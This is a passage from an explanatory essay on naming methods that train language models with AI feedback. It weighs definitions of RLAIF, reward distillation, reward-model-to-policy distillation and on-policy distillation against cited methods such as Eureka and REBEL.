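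The definition also excludes rewards that a model writes as code. Murphy describes Eureka, a 2024 system in which a language model writes reward functions in Python, a separate policy trains on each, and the language model revises the functions based on the results. One policy learned to spin a pen with a simulated robot hand. The language model wrote the criteria for scoring the hand's movements but did not score them itself, so Eureka uses AI to design rewards in a different way.

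The strongest objection is that the definition leaves out DPO on AI labels, which Sharma and colleagues call RLAIF and which Liu, Shi and Sun's wording includes. It seems odd for the name to depend on the optimiser when the feedback is identical. A researcher who looked only for work that fits this narrow definition would miss much of the evidence on whether AI feedback works.

Lambert's wider term, "AI feedback", resolves most of this, since "DPO on AI feedback" describes the method exactly and still turns up in a search for AI feedback. The online method of Guo and colleagues is harder to classify because it uses a DPO-style loss but keeps training on newly generated responses, as reinforcement learning does. Any dividing line will be partly arbitrary, so the safest course is to name the algorithm and say whether the policy trained on newly generated responses.

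### Wordings for reward distillation

"Reward distillation" is best used with a qualifier, because the term alone doesn't specify the teacher or the student. Three narrower names cover the main uses.

> Judge-to-reward-model distillation: training a reward model to reproduce the verdicts, probabilities or scores that a judge gave to a set of responses.

The term "reward distillation" is useful when the question is how faithfully the reward model copies its judge. The objection to it is that it is just a grander name for the first half of canonical RLAIF. If the labels are plain verdicts, the training is ordinary supervised learning. A writer should state the form of the labels and use the term only when the teacher is a model.

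Reward-model-to-policy distillation trains a policy on a fixed set of responses so that the differences between its implicit rewards match the differences between a reward model's scores.

This definition covers the methods of Fisch and colleagues and of Mao and colleagues. It excludes reinforcement learning against the same reward model, even though that method also passes the reward model's preferences to the policy.

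The phrase "on a fixed set of responses" is open to objection because REBEL, by Gao and colleagues, uses the same squared loss but has the policy write new responses in every round. Its first round would therefore count as distillation and its later rounds as reinforcement learning, although the loss stays the same. Kim and colleagues use "reward distillation" for the whole class, including the repeated version. Without the restriction, though, the term would overlap with canonical RLAIF whenever the reward model had learned from a judge. A writer who prefers the wider use can call REBEL "repeated reward-model-to-policy distillation", which at least tells the reader that the data change.

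> On-policy distillation: training a student on responses that it writes itself, with a teacher's probabilities for each next token as the signal.

On-policy distillation can be counted as reward distillation because it is also a form of reinforcement learning, with the teacher's signal as the reward. Some writers will object to that label, and they have a good case. Shen and colleagues found that a model's probabilities can be a much poorer guide to a correct answer than its verdicts, and the term "on-policy distillation" is clear enough without the word "reward".

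Some methods need two of these names. Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 with a judge's hints, for example, should be called both "AI feedback" and "on-policy distillation".
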